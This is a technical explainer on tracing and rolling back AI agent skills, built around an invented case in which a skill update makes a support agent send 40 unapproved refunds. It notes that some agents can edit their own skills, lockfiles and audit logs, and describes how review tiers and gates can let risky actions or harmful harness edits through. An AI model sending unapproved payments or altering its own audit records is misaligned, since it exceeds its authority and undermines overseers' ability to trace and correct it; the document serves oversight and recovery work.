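Agents generally load skills from four kinds of location. A user location is a folder in one person's home directory, and its skills apply to all of that person's work on the machine. A project location is a folder inside a code repository, so everyone who downloads the repository gets its skills. An organisation location is a folder that an administrator controls. A plugin contains its own skills, which are available wherever someone enables the plugin.

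When two copies share a name, precedence rules usually determine which one runs. According to Anthropic, in Claude Code an organisation's copy takes precedence over a user's, and a user's over a project's. An old copy in someone's home folder can therefore run instead of the one the team reviewed and committed to the repository. The open-source agent OpenClaw puts the workspace copy first, then copies under the user's account, then those shipped with the product. If a team moves the same folders from Claude Code to OpenClaw, a different version may run even though no file has changed.

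Codex has no such ranking. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* explains that Codex does not merge skills with the same name and that both can appear in its list. A log entry with only the skill's name would not identify which copy ran.

Xia and colleagues describe the choice of order as a trade-off between local fit and central authority. A project's own copy may suit the work better, but an organisation's copy may include company policy. For a skill that handles payments, a company would normally want the organisation's copy to take precedence.

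Hermes Agent keeps its skills in one main folder, which Nous Research's *Skills System* calls the "source of truth". This folder holds skills from its online hub and skills the agent writes itself. Hermes can also read external folders, such as one a team shares. According to *Skills System*, the agent saves all its edits in the main folder, and the main folder's copy takes precedence. If an agent revised a shared skill, its version would presumably hide the shared one on that machine, and the team's later corrections would have no effect there.

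| Product | Main locations | If two copies share a name | Installation record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Managed settings folder; `~/.claude/skills`; `.claude/skills` in the repository; plugins; the user's claude.ai account | Organisation, then user, then project. Plugin skills keep a separate name. | Optional log event when someone installs a plugin |
| Codex | `.agents/skills` in the repository; `~/.agents/skills`; `/etc/codex/skills`; built-in skills | Both can appear | None described in the skills documentation |
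| OpenClaw | Workspace `skills` folder; `~/.openclaw/skills`; built-in skills; extra folders | Workspace, then user, then built-in, then extra | Lockfile kept by the ClawHub client |
| Hermes Agent | `~/.hermes/skills`; external folders | Main folder first | Lockfile and audit log for hub skills; a list of built-in skills |

Nous Research keeps the Hermes lockfile and audit log inside the skills folder. The agent can modify or delete any skill in that folder, so a company should check whether the agent can also write to those two files.

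Searching the listed folders may still miss a copy. Developers often make a second working copy of a repository, called a worktree. If it has no skills folder, recent versions of Claude Code load the main copy's project skills instead, so a search of the worktree would find nothing. Claude Code also follows links to folders elsewhere on the disk. Its cloud sessions do not read the home folder, so the same person may get version 1.5 of a skill on a laptop and version 1.4 in the cloud.

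Paths also change over time. OpenAI's earlier documentation listed `.codex/skills` as the place to save project skills, so a company that adopted Codex early may still have copies there.

### How gh skill records where a copy came from

By April 2026, GitHub had released a public preview of gh skill, a command that installs skills from GitHub repositories for dozens of different agents. When it installs a skill, it writes three facts into the metadata at the top of SKILL.md:

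- the repository that the skill came from
- the ref, which is the tag, branch or commit that the installer used
- the tree SHA, a digest of the skill's source folder computed by git, the version-control software that GitHub is built on.

If the user does not specify a version, the command installs the latest tagged release, or the current state of the main branch if the repository has no releases. Two people who run the same command a week apart may therefore get different versions of a skill. The `--pin` option fixes the installation to a tag or a commit, and later updates skip pinned skills. A commit is safer because someone who controls the repository may be able to move a tag to different files. Publishers can prevent this by making their releases immutable, but GitHub does not require it.

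The companion command, `gh skill update`, searches the folders of all the agents it supports and compares each stored tree SHA with the current one in the source repository, so it detects changed files even if the publisher kept the old version number. The command normally prompts for confirmation before installing, but with the `--all` option it updates every unpinned skill without prompting. In the invented example, pinning refund-helper to 1.4 would have kept this command from installing 1.5.

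The check looks for changes at the source. Based on GitHub's description, it would not reveal an edit to the installed copy, because the stored tree SHA would stay the same. A digest recomputed from the installed files will not match the published one, because gh skill has added its own lines to SKILL.md. A publisher's signature over the original file would fail for the same reason. The company should therefore record a digest of the folder immediately after installation, along with the tree SHA.

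Installing a skill for one agent can also make it available to others. GitHub's *gh skill install* explains that Copilot, Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and several other agents share the project folder `.agents/skills`. If a company approved a skill for Codex only, an employee who opened the project in Cursor could still use it. Users can also choose a custom folder, which the update command may not search.

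### Records in the copy and central inventories

GitHub put the tracking data inside the skill because people, agents and scripts often move skills. If an employee copies the folder to another machine, the recorded repository and ref go with it. But anyone who edits the skill can change that data, or alter the instructions and leave the publisher's release listed as the source.

A central lockfile or inventory can be stored with the approvals, where neither the agent nor most employees can change it. But it lists only what somebody entered or what went through the official installer, so it misses a folder that an employee copies by hand.

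Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, recommends a table listing each skill's name, tools and data access, approval boundaries, owner, source and digest, and last review date. He advises teams to log every addition, change and removal, and to review unused skills each quarter. The advice comes from a personal blog and includes no measurements of how quickly inventories go out of date. The table also has no column for location, so a skill with three copies could have only one row.

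The inventory needs regular comparison with the machines themselves. A scanner can list the skill folders it finds and compute their digests. Three kinds of discrepancy are worth investigating:

- A copy on a machine but not in the inventory is an unrecorded installation. Trent calls these "shadow installs".
- A copy whose digest differs from the inventory has drifted, through an update or an edit.
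- A copy in the inventory but not on the machine may have moved, or someone may have removed it without recording this.

A scan can read the metadata inside each copy, which suggests where the copy came from, and use the central digest to check whether that is still correct.

*Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) describes a SkillBOM, a machine-readable inventory of the skills, software packages and outside services in a dependency graph. It can exchange data with SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials. For refund-helper, this inventory could show which other skills use the same payment service, but not whether an agent used any of them on a given day.

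### What was available and what took part

Xia and colleagues separate three states that a plain inventory combines. A skill is available if it is in a location the agent can inspect. It is selectable once the harness offers it for use, usually by showing the model its name and a short description. It is active once the harness supplies the skill's instructions or applies its code in the run.

An available skill may never become selectable. Codex limits its initial list of skills to about 2% of the model's context window, or to 8,000 characters if it doesn't know the window's size, so it leaves some skills out when the collection is very large. The set of available skills can also change during a session. Claude Code loads skills from some subfolders only after it reads or edits a file there, and it picks up edits to SKILL.md without a restart. A list made at the start of the session could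 therefore omit a skill that ran, or give the wrong version.

Xia and colleagues propose recording these states in a Runtime Skill-BOM, a list of skills for a single run. Each entry gives a skill's identity, source and version, and records whether the harness offered, selected, activated or excluded it. The list also links permission decisions to the actions they governed and records relations between skills, such as one skill causing another to load.

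A harness could write this list during the run, or someone could assemble it afterwards from separate logs. Assembling it later avoids a new file for every run, but works only if the logs share identifiers for the run and the skill. Xia and colleagues warn that an incomplete list can create false assurance. If the harness did not log a skill, a reader might take its absence from the list as evidence that it played no part in the run.

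Parts of the design, such as lockfiles, digests and logs of skill calls, exist in current software, but the complete Runtime Skill-BOM is still a proposal.

*Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (Gao, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs these stages from the logs of different coding agents. The system marks a stage as unknown when the logs do not support it. It also grades its evidence so a user can tell a recorded event from an inferred diagnosis.

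Gao found that the connections to different agents exposed very different information. Some showed no skill runs, some showed complete runs but nothing resembling a failure, and others showed failure-like events in every session, including the clean ones. If a company used such data to compare failure rates between agents, the differences would mostly reflect what the agents' logs recorded.

### Evidence in eight agent systems

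The mapping by Xia and colleagues covered Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent, Aeon, OpenClaw, Microsoft Agent Framework and Snowflake Cortex Agents. They rated nine responsibilities for each system as realised, partly realised or not established, based mostly on its developer's documentation.

Six of the nine concern supplying skills, choosing them for a run and controlling actions. The systems realised these in 47 of 48 cases. The remaining three belong to the evidence and feedback layer, which accounts for 14 of the 15 weaker ratings:

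| Responsibility | Realised | Partly realised | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing evidence of a run | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Checking whether a skill met its own criteria | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Turning evidence into reviewed revisions | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Even the "realised" ratings in this table depend on an optional setting or workflow, except the one for Copilot CLI's capture of evidence.

If the company configures their logging, Claude Code and Codex can use shared identifiers to link a skill's use to the permission decisions and tool results. But Xia and colleagues found that the event formats of both products include the skill's name but not its revision. Copilot CLI retains the skill content it loaded, which an auditor could compare with saved versions.

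Anthropic's documentation supports the finding for Claude Code. The documented event for an activated skill includes the skill's name, what triggered it and the kind of location it came from, but no version or digest. By default, the event replaces the name of a company's own skill with a placeholder, so refund-helper would look the same as any other in-house skill unless an administrator turned on detailed logging.

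Claude Code offers two partial ways around the missing version. A company can distribute the skill in a plugin, because Claude Code can log each plugin's declared version when a session starts, but a declared version is weaker evidence than a digest. The company can also log the full requests sent to the model, which include the loaded skill text. An auditor could match that text to a saved version, but the log would also contain customers' conversations and might not include scripts that ran without the model reading them.

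Xia and colleagues chose the eight systems for variety, so the totals do not estimate how common these gaps are across the market. They had already used the same systems to develop the architecture they were testing, and the first author did the rating alone. A "not established" rating means the reviewed evidence did not show the feature, which may still exist. The products also change quickly, so the ratings may become outdated.

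### Which copy of refund-helper sent refund R-517?

This continues the invented example, and assumes that the support team's agent follows Claude Code's precedence rules. On 15 September, a customer asks about refund R-517, which went out on 10 September at 14:22. A search finds three copies of refund-helper:

| Copy | Location | Version on 10 September | Version on 15 September |
|---|---|---|---|
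| A | User folder of the support agent's account | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| B | Project folder on the same machine | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| C | An employee's laptop | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The support manager restored copy A to version 1.4 on 14 September, so all three folders now look the same. The investigator has to work from the logs:

1. Start with the payment. The payment server's log shows that the support agent's credential sent R-517. The employee's laptop uses a different credential, which rules out copy C. The log also gives a reference number for the agent's tool call.
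2. Find the run. The agent's log contains the same reference number, along with an identifier for the user's prompt. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes how a shared prompt identifier links all the events that follow from one prompt in Cowork, another of the company's agent products. Without the reference number, the investigator would have to match the time and order number, which could fail if two runs overlapped.
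3. Find the active skill. An event at 14:20 shows that the agent activated refund-helper from the user folder. This rules out copy B. The investigator should also check earlier prompts in the session, because instructions loaded then can remain in the conversation.
4. Establish the version. The updater's log shows that version 1.5 replaced 1.4 in copy A on 7 September. Digests computed on the nights before and after the refund both begin 7c1e, which matches version 1.5. The session began on the morning of 10 September, so it could not have retained text from before the update.
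5. Compare the behaviour. The agent called the tool that sends refunds, as version 1.5 instructs. This fits the other evidence, but would be weak on its own because the agent already had permission to send refunds.

The investigator can conclude that copy A was active, at version 1.5, when the agent sent R-517. The logs record the activation, but the version is an inference, which would be wrong if someone had swapped the file after one nightly check and restored it before the next. Without the updater's log or the nightly digests, the correct entry for the version would be "unknown".

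A Runtime Skill-BOM written during the run would have made the fourth step unnecessary. Its entries might have looked like this, with the digests shortened:

| Skill and location | Version and digest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| refund-helper, user folder | 1.5, 7c1e | Activated at 14:20 |
| refund-helper, project folder | 1.4, a94b | Excluded because the user copy took precedence |
| order-lookup, project folder | 2.0, 3d90 | Offered to the model but not activated |

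## How is a rollback designed?

Once the company knows that version 1.5 sent the refunds, it has to decide how much to undo. People use "rollback" for at least four different operations:

| Operation | What happens | When it fits | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling | The harness stops loading the capability, but the files stay. | An incident has begun and nobody knows the cause yet. | Files, memory and outside effects |
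| Uninstalling | Staff delete every copy that an agent could load. | Nobody needs the capability, or its publisher is hostile. | Memory and outside effects |
| Restoring an earlier version | Staff replace the current files with saved ones. | The earlier version worked and its approval still holds. | Memory and outside effects of the bad version |
| Restoring a whole system state | Staff return files, settings and memory to one saved moment. | Several changes interacted, or nobody can tell what an intruder changed. | Outside effects. Good work done since then is lost. |

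Staff usually disable the skill first because this is quick and easy to reverse, and it preserves the evidence. Disabling may not affect a session that has already loaded the skill's instructions, so staff should also end running sessions. Before uninstalling the skill, they should save a copy where investigators can read it but no agent can load it.

### Internal state, workflows and outside effects

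Ding and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rollback by what each one repairs:

- Internal-state rollback reverts something the agent system stores, such as a memory entry.
- Workflow rollback deals with a task that stopped partway. Suppose refund-helper had promised a customer money and created a draft, but not sent the refund. Someone would have to cancel the draft and correct the promise.
- External-effect rollback undoes a completed action in another system, such as a payment or a deletion.

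*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains why restoring an agent's context and restoring the outside world differ so much in difficulty. The context is data, so software can always cut it back to an earlier point. Whether anyone can restore the outside world depends on the action. Steinder and Franke similarly divide tool calls into reversible, compensable and irreversible. A mistaken refund is usually compensable. It has no exact inverse, but the company can ask the customer to return the money, and the customer may refuse.

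*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any policy permitting an action with side effects should also state how to compensate for it. The company would then decide on the remedy when it grants the permission, not during the incident. The paper also warns that when several agents act at once, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. For example, if a second agent has already counted the 40 refunds in a sales report, recovering the money makes that report wrong.

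### Saving the old contents before each write

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a harness from Amazon that saves the prior state automatically:

1. Before a file tool writes to a file, the harness saves the file's current contents in Git's object store.
2. At the end of the agent's turn, the harness bundles that turn's saved contents into one commit.
3. An undo journal records this commit and the agent's position in its own version history.
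4. To rewind to an earlier turn, the harness restores every file changed since then and resets the version history.

Only the harness writes the journal, so the agent cannot edit it directly. In L3M's formal model, a write can be undone only if the file still holds exactly what that write left there. If somebody has edited the file since, the undo fails instead of overwriting the newer work.

Eisenach and colleagues prove that a restored file matches the one it replaced, assuming Git returns what it stored. The saved contents last only until Git's routine clean-up deletes them. Refund-helper 1.5 ran for a week before anyone noticed the refunds, so a three-day retention period would have left nothing to restore.

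### Version history and switchable installations

A skill library can also keep every released version. In *SkillWiki* (2026), each change starts as a candidate and goes through a snapshot, a comparison with the current version, a review and a release, instead of overwriting the skill directly. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) keeps old versions on disk for audit, but the agent loads only the highest-numbered one. Rolling back would presumably mean releasing the old text under a higher number, as with Metere's rule against older signed versions.

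Nix, a package manager that Dolstra (2006) presented in *The Purely Functional Software Deployment Model*, makes it simpler to switch back. Dolstra observed that undoing an upgrade requires two things: a memory of the old configuration and a way to reproduce it. Ordinary installers often lose both by overwriting files. Nix avoids this in three steps:

1. It puts the new version in its own location and leaves the old one untouched.
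2. It creates a new "generation", which identifies the complete set of installed packages.
3. It changes a single link so that it points to the new generation.

The last step is atomic, meaning it happens completely or not at all, so an interrupted upgrade cannot leave a mixture of old and new files in use. A rollback simply points the link at the previous generation, according to *Profiles* in the manual for Lix, a project derived from Nix. According to *Nix* (2026), old generations stay available until someone deletes them, and the NixOS operating system lists them in its start-up menu.

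A company could store refund-helper 1.4 and 1.5 in separate read-only folders and have the agent load whichever one a link named "current" points to. It could then restore 1.4 with one command that points the link back to that folder.

However, the "previous" generation may not be the one the current generation descends from. An early commit message preserved in Lix's code history gives an example. A user at generation 42 switches back to 39 and installs something, which creates generation 43. Generation 43 descends from 39, but the rollback command at the time would have returned to 42, because the software stored generations as a linear sequence.

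Suppose generation 1 of refund-helper holds version 1.4 and generation 2 holds version 1.5. Staff return to generation 1 and then correct a spelling mistake, which creates generation 3. If they later want to undo the correction and ask for the "previous" generation, they may get generation 2 and reinstall version 1.5. A rollback command should therefore name its target by digest.

A Nix rollback also restores only what Nix manages. *Purely Functional System Configuration Management*, which introduced NixOS, applies the method to the static parts of a system, such as programs and configuration files. *Package upgrades in FOSS distributions* (2009) points out that some upgrade actions, such as changes to the database of user accounts, do not fit this model. An agent's memory does not fit it either, because it changes with every session.

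Filesystem snapshots can cover such data, but each one takes up more space the longer a system keeps it. A company could keep skill versions indefinitely, since they are small, and keep memory snapshots for a fixed period longer than it usually takes to notice a fault.

### Restoring context and environment together

If a rollback restores only files or only memory, the agent's memory no longer matches its surroundings. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this mismatch within individual tasks.

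Their software saves a checkpoint each time the model is about to make a decision. The checkpoint at step t is a pair:

dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ)

Here cₜ is the agent's context and sₜ is the state of its workspace folder. When an agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the context and folder from that checkpoint, adds the note to the context and lets the agent continue.

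Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every submission, a checking program told the agent the first requirement it had failed. With GPT-5.4, the results were:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Rewind without restoring the workspace | 43.9% |
| Rewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
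| Rewind without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than not rewinding. The agent returned to an earlier point in its reasoning, but the files still contained changes from its abandoned attempt. Restoring only the files was barely better than not rewinding. Restoring only the files resembles reinstalling refund-helper 1.4 while the agent still reads the memories that 1.5 wrote, although the experiment did not test installed skills.

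In a separate test on 50 runs that had already failed, agents that could rewind completed 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that continued from the same point. The main result probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work, because the team built its tasks around operations that are hard to undo, such as rewriting a repository's history. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

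AgentRewind restores only the workspace folder, so it cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service. It also relies on the checking program to reveal that a run is failing. Refund-helper had no such sign of failure, since every payment it made appeared to succeed.

### How L3M classifies tools by what it can undo

If nobody can undo an action, the time to intervene is before it happens. L3M uses this idea to decide which tool calls need review. It gives each kind of effect, such as writing a file or contacting a website, one of four undo guarantees, and each guarantee has a default tier:

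| Undo guarantee | Meaning | Default tier |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The effect changes nothing. | Jail |
| Reversible | The harness can restore what was there. | Tame |
| Agent-reversible | The harness can restore the agent's own state, but outsiders may have seen the effect. | Feral |
| Irreversible | The harness cannot undo the effect. | Wild |

A tool has the weakest rollback guarantee of any of its effects. For example, a tool that reads orders (read-only), writes refund drafts (reversible) and sends payments (irreversible) is classed as irreversible, even when an agent uses it only for drafting. Separate tools for drafting and sending would let the harness treat drafts more leniently.

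L3M computes this classification from the tool's code. A developer may declare a tool less reversible than its effects suggest, but if the developer declares it more reversible, the harness does not start.

The one exception is that a tool with irreversible effects still counts as tame if permission tokens limit the reach of every effect. For example, L3M classes uploading code as tame because the token only allows uploads to repositories that a person approved in advance. Running arbitrary shell commands is neither reversible nor limited in this way, so under the default settings every such call goes to a reviewing model. A person decides only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree.

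The exception saves human attention, but it would be risky for payments. A token might limit refunds to existing customers and to $100 per order. L3M's rule would then class sending refunds as tame, and all 40 refunds could go out without review. Eisenach and colleagues caution that a tier shows which operations get reviewed, not whether they are harmless. A provenance record should therefore state separately whether the company can undo an action and what limits apply to it.

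### When a later skill depends on the version being removed

The second difficulty Dolstra lists with removing software is that other parts of the system may still be using it. In the invented example, the finance team installed a skill called refund-report on its own agent on 12 September. The skill reads the files that refund-helper writes and adds up the week's refunds. Version 1.5 of refund-helper writes amounts in cents, while version 1.4 writes them in dollars.

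The record for refund-helper 1.5 correctly states that no other skill calls it, but it misses the dependency of refund-report, which only reads refund-helper's files. After the support manager restores version 1.4, an $80 draft appears in the file as 80 instead of 8000. Refund-report reads this as 80 cents without crashing, and the weekly total is wrong by a factor of 100.

The company has several options:

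- It can remove refund-report as well, which is simple but costs finance a useful report.
- It can change refund-report to read dollars. The new version then needs its own tests and approval.
- It can add a small converter that multiplies the amounts by 100. This is quick, but the converter is another installed capability that needs a record.
- It can ask the publisher for a version that writes cents but does not send refunds. This may be the best long-term answer, but it is too slow for an incident.

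Nix would keep version 1.5 installed for refund-report while the support agent used 1.4. This works well for ordinary software libraries, but here it would keep a version the company wants to withdraw. The company would do better to suspend refund-report first, restore version 1.4, change refund-report to read dollars, and test the two together before finance uses the report again. In general, staff should stop a dependent skill before the one it depends on, and restart them in the opposite order.

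Some dependencies involve no shared files. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied small skills trained into language models. Of 72 skills, 70 would have passed a test on their own, yet every pair interfered when a model had to apply both in one call. The study presents this as a reason to test text-based skills in pairs, not as proof that they behave like trained ones. It also suggests retesting the neighbours of any replaced skill. Order can matter, so a team with 12 skills would have 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs to test. Most teams would have to limit the tests to skills that share data or often run together.

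### Reverting one change or restoring an earlier date

The company could restore the agent's entire state from 6 September, the night before the update, instead of reverting only refund-helper. Suppose the agent wrote 90 memory entries during the following week, 12 of them in runs that used refund-helper 1.5. Restoring the old state would remove all 90, including 78 unrelated to the fault. If one of those 78 recorded a new returns address, the agent would go back to giving customers the old one.

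Reverting one change keeps the 78 entries but requires a complete list of what came from refund-helper. If a thirteenth entry is missing from the log, it stays active. Restoring the state from the earlier date removes that entry even if no one has found it.

One of the tasks in *AgentRewind* illustrates the trade-off. Agents had to repair a software library and then produce a catalogue without altering six deliberately damaged test files. All three methods began by running the catalogue program with a wrong setting or made other errors along the way:

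- The agent that continued from its current state had overwritten the six files. It recreated files that looked damaged in the right way, but their contents differed from the originals.
- The agent that restarted from the beginning got the original files back each time, but also lost its finished repairs. It failed in 26 attempts.
- The agent with AgentRewind returned to the point just before it ran the catalogue program. It kept the repairs, recovered the six files and completed the task.

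This is a single case, but it supports going back no further than necessary when staff know where the fault began.

*REVISE* (2026) describes a more selective method for workflows whose instructions change partway through. Its software tracks which pieces of work depend on the changed instruction, and keeps later pieces only when it can prove they are still valid. The company could apply the same principle to memory by restoring the state of 6 September, then adding back each entry whose log shows that refund-helper 1.5 did not contribute to it. Entries of unknown origin would stay suspended until someone reviewed them. This takes more work than either simple method, but it limits the damage when the records are incomplete.

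### Five accepted edits and a sixth that failed

A selective rollback also depends on someone identifying the change that caused the problem. *HarnessX* (2026) shows how people can fail to do this even with good records. In this system, AI agents repeatedly edit another agent's harness. Every accepted edit has a rollback target and a manifest that lists the changed components and expected effects. The system also archives rejected edits with the reasons for rejection.

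An automatic gate rejects any edit that causes a previously solved task to fail. In one experiment, the agent handled customer-service conversations for a telecoms company, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model. In each of rounds 2 to 6, the system added another "reminder" rule to the agent's instructions, and each addition passed the gate. The share of tasks in which the agent complied with the company's rules changed as follows:

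| Point in the experiment | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Start | 89.5% |
| Round 4 | 100% |
| Round 6, after five reminders | 94.7% |
| Round 7, after the sixth reminder | 80.7% |

The sixth reminder conflicted with earlier ones and caused a 14-percentage-point drop. A reviewing agent had noticed that all five earlier edits were of the same type, but it approved the sixth because most of the benefits predicted for those five had occurred.

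The gate missed the build-up because of how it counted success. It gave the agent two attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if either attempt succeeded. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)²

At p = 0.9 this is 99%, and at p = 0.6 it is still 84%. An edit can therefore make a task far less reliable and still have a good chance of passing. After several such edits, a small further conflict can cause many tasks to fail at once.

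Undoing only the sixth edit would have returned the agent to its round 6 instructions, which already scored 5.3 points below the peak. The conflicts among the first five reminders would have remained and could have interacted with the next edit. The system had recovered by round 9, after it replaced all the reminders with a structural change.

The same weakness hurt performance more on GAIA, a set of 103 research questions. With GPT-5.4 and a single harness for every question, the success rate fell from 73.8% to 49.5% over 15 rounds. When the system kept separate versions of the harness for different groups of questions, the rate reached 87.4% and did not decline. Each comparison rests on one experiment, and HarnessX did not test either harness on new questions. Still, the result supports giving separate teams separate installations where possible, so that a change or rollback for one team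 cannot affect another.

### Testing the whole system at intervals

The gate judged each edit separately, so it had the same weakness as class approvals, where a series of acceptable updates can add up to a bad result. Periodically testing the whole system against a fixed earlier version can reveal the accumulated loss.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, ran each version four times on a complete set of 100 tasks before deciding whether to adopt it. They saved the source code, settings and test records of each adopted version. They reported both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved in all four runs, because one can rise while the other falls.

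Their tests of the harness by Lin and colleagues, whose edits came with predictions, show why the second figure is useful. On 89 tasks with GPT-6-sol, that harness averaged 78.1%, almost the same as the 78.7% of Terminus-2, a simpler harness. But it solved only 54 tasks in all four runs, while Terminus-2 solved 61. A company that looked only at the average would have missed this loss of reliability.

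Even these figures, like AgentEvolver's totals, do not show which tasks became worse. Wang and colleagues point out that identifying those tasks requires comparing results task by task. For refund-helper, a rise in correctly handled late parcels should not hide new errors with duplicate requests.

A whole-system test of 100 tasks with four runs each takes 400 runs per version, which is too many to repeat for every spelling correction. A company could run a short test after each change and the full test every week, after every fifth change, and before any change that lets the agent do something it cannot undo. When a full test passes, the company should save the system's complete state as a known good rollback target. If a later test fails and nobody can find a single cause, staff can return to that state and add the changes back one at a time.

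### Specifying the reversal path

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should be a tested recovery procedure rather than an informal instruction to restore an old prompt. Its recovery package may include the earlier configuration, the versions of tools and interfaces, the settings that turn features on or route requests, and any steps needed to convert data. It also covers whether the older version can read the current format of the agent's memory. Without that information, staff could restore the older version correctly and then find that it cannot read the stored memory.

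The company should write the rollback procedure before it installs a capability. The conditions that trigger a rollback should be specific enough that staff do not have to debate them during an incident. An example skill document in *Parametric Skills* (2026) requires a rollback if more than 1% of requests fail, any data is corrupted, or response times more than double. Refund-helper also needs triggers for actions that succeed technically but nobody approved.

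This is an invented reversal path for any update to refund-helper:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent sends any refund, creates a draft for the wrong customer, or fails on more than 1% of requests in a day. |
| Authorised person | The support manager or a named deputy may disable the skill. The finance manager or a named deputy may change the payment credential. Either may start without waiting for the other. |
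| Target state | Version 1.4 (digest begins a94b; full digest on file), memory without entries from runs of the faulty version, and a payment credential that allows only drafts |
| Order of steps | The eight steps below |
| Checks afterwards | The digest matches in every location. The agent drafts an $80 refund correctly, cannot send it, and cannot retrieve a suspended memory entry. Refund-report gives the right total. |
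| Rehearsal | Before the first update, every six months, and after any change of model or payment tool server |

The steps are:

1. Finance removes the right to send refunds from the payment credential.
2. The support manager disables refund-helper, turns off automatic updates and ends running sessions.
3. Staff copy the current files, memory and logs to storage that the agent cannot change.
4. They suspend refund-report and any other skill that uses refund-helper's output.
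5. They restore version 1.4 in every recorded location, including the images used to set up new machines.
6. They suspend the memory entries and skills that came from runs of the faulty version.
7. They carry out the checks, then restart refund-helper first and its dependent skills afterwards.
8. Finance reviews the refunds already sent.

The incident record for version 1.5 listed revoking the payment credential fourth, after the steps that the support manager could take alone. It should come first, because it stops further payments even if the team has missed a copy of the skill. Staff should save the evidence before repairing anything, since restoring old memory could overwrite the entries that explain what happened. If a step fails, they should record how far they got and leave the skill disabled.

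For the rehearsal, the company can copy the agent to a test machine with a dummy payment server. It installs a version that sends refunds, lets the agent make a few dummy payments and write some memory entries, and then asks someone who did not write the plan to follow it. The rehearsal should start from a snapshot at least a week old, because a real fault may take that long to notice. The team should time each step and note where the person needed help. If the deputy in finance turns out to lack permission to change the payment credential, the company can fix that in an afternoon, before an agent is sending real money.

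## What remains after a capability is removed?

Restoring refund-helper 1.4 removes the faulty skill but leaves most of what version 1.5 produced. Staff can deal with these leftovers in four ways. They can delete an item, which means removing every copy. They can recompute it from inputs that exclude the fault. They can revoke it, so that it no longer influences what the agent does, whether or not the data stays. If the effect lies outside the company's systems, they can usually only compensate for it.

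In the invented example, the leftovers sort like this:

| What remains | Treatment | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of version 1.5, including those in backups | Delete | Save one copy for investigators and remove the rest. |
| Memory entries M-201 to M-212 | Revoke, then delete | Suspend all 12, and rewrite any that also hold a useful fact. |
| The skill the agent built from the runs | Revoke, then recompute | Stop the agent from loading it. If anyone needs it, rebuild it from runs of version 1.4. |
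| Files of refund amounts, and the weekly totals in refund-report | Recompute | Correct the files and run the report again. |
| The payment credential's right to send refunds | Revoke | Limit the credential to drafts. |
| Refunds R-501 to R-540 | Compensate | Check each refund against its order, and ask for repayment where the customer was not owed the money. |

Staff should normally revoke an item before they delete it, for the same reasons that they disable a skill before uninstalling it.

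The list also has to include later entries that were based on the original ones. Suppose a run on 13 September read the false entry about refunds under $100 without loading refund-helper, and wrote a new entry based on it. A search for runs that loaded refund-helper would miss the new entry. To find it, staff have to follow the links from each of the 12 original entries to every run that read it.

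### Compensating for the 40 refunds

The idea of a compensating action comes from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, dealt with transactions that take hours or days. A database normally locks the data that a transaction uses, so a long transaction can block everyone else. They proposed splitting it into a "saga", a series of short transactions T₁ to Tₙ that each take effect immediately. The designer also supplies a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each step that the system may have to undo. Either the whole series completes or, if it stops after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

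T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensating transaction offsets the effect of its step, but it may not restore the exact earlier state, because other people may already have acted on the result.

For a refund, T₁ could create the draft, T₂ send the money and T₃ tell the customer. The compensations would then correct the message (C₃), recover the money (C₂) and cancel the draft (C₁). The guarantee holds only if every compensation eventually succeeds, and the customer may refuse to return the money.

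*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* applies a similar rule to agents. The harness keeps a transcript of every operation with side effects since the last checkpoint, and a rollback runs the inverse of each operation that has one. The tools have to offer those inverse operations. If the payment server cannot request a repayment, finance staff have to write to customers themselves.

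The company should not try to recover all 40 refunds automatically. Suppose finance finds that 34 of the customers were owed the money. Those refunds were unauthorised, but taking the money back would be a second mistake, so finance only has to record its decision to let them stand. Of the other six customers, four repay, one refuses and one has closed the account, so the company records the last two refunds as losses. Each repayment request also affects a customer, so it needs its own approver and a reference to the original refund.

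Some effects, such as an email that reveals one customer's address to another, have no useful compensation. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying such effects before enabling an update and controlling them more strictly.

### Undoing the fault and rerunning what depended on it

Totals, summaries and derived skills can be partly right. Deleting them all wastes good work, and keeping them all preserves the fault. Retro, a system for repairing a Linux computer after a break-in, offers a more selective method. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010) presented it at the OSDI conference in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*. It works in five steps:

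1. During normal operation, Retro records a graph of which actions read and changed which objects, such as files.
2. After a break-in, an administrator identifies the unwanted action.
3. Retro restores the objects that this action changed.
4. It then reruns legitimate actions that used those objects, this time without the intruder's changes.
5. It skips any action whose relevant inputs are the same as before, so the repair does not spread through the whole system.

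Retro uses compensating actions for effects outside the computer.

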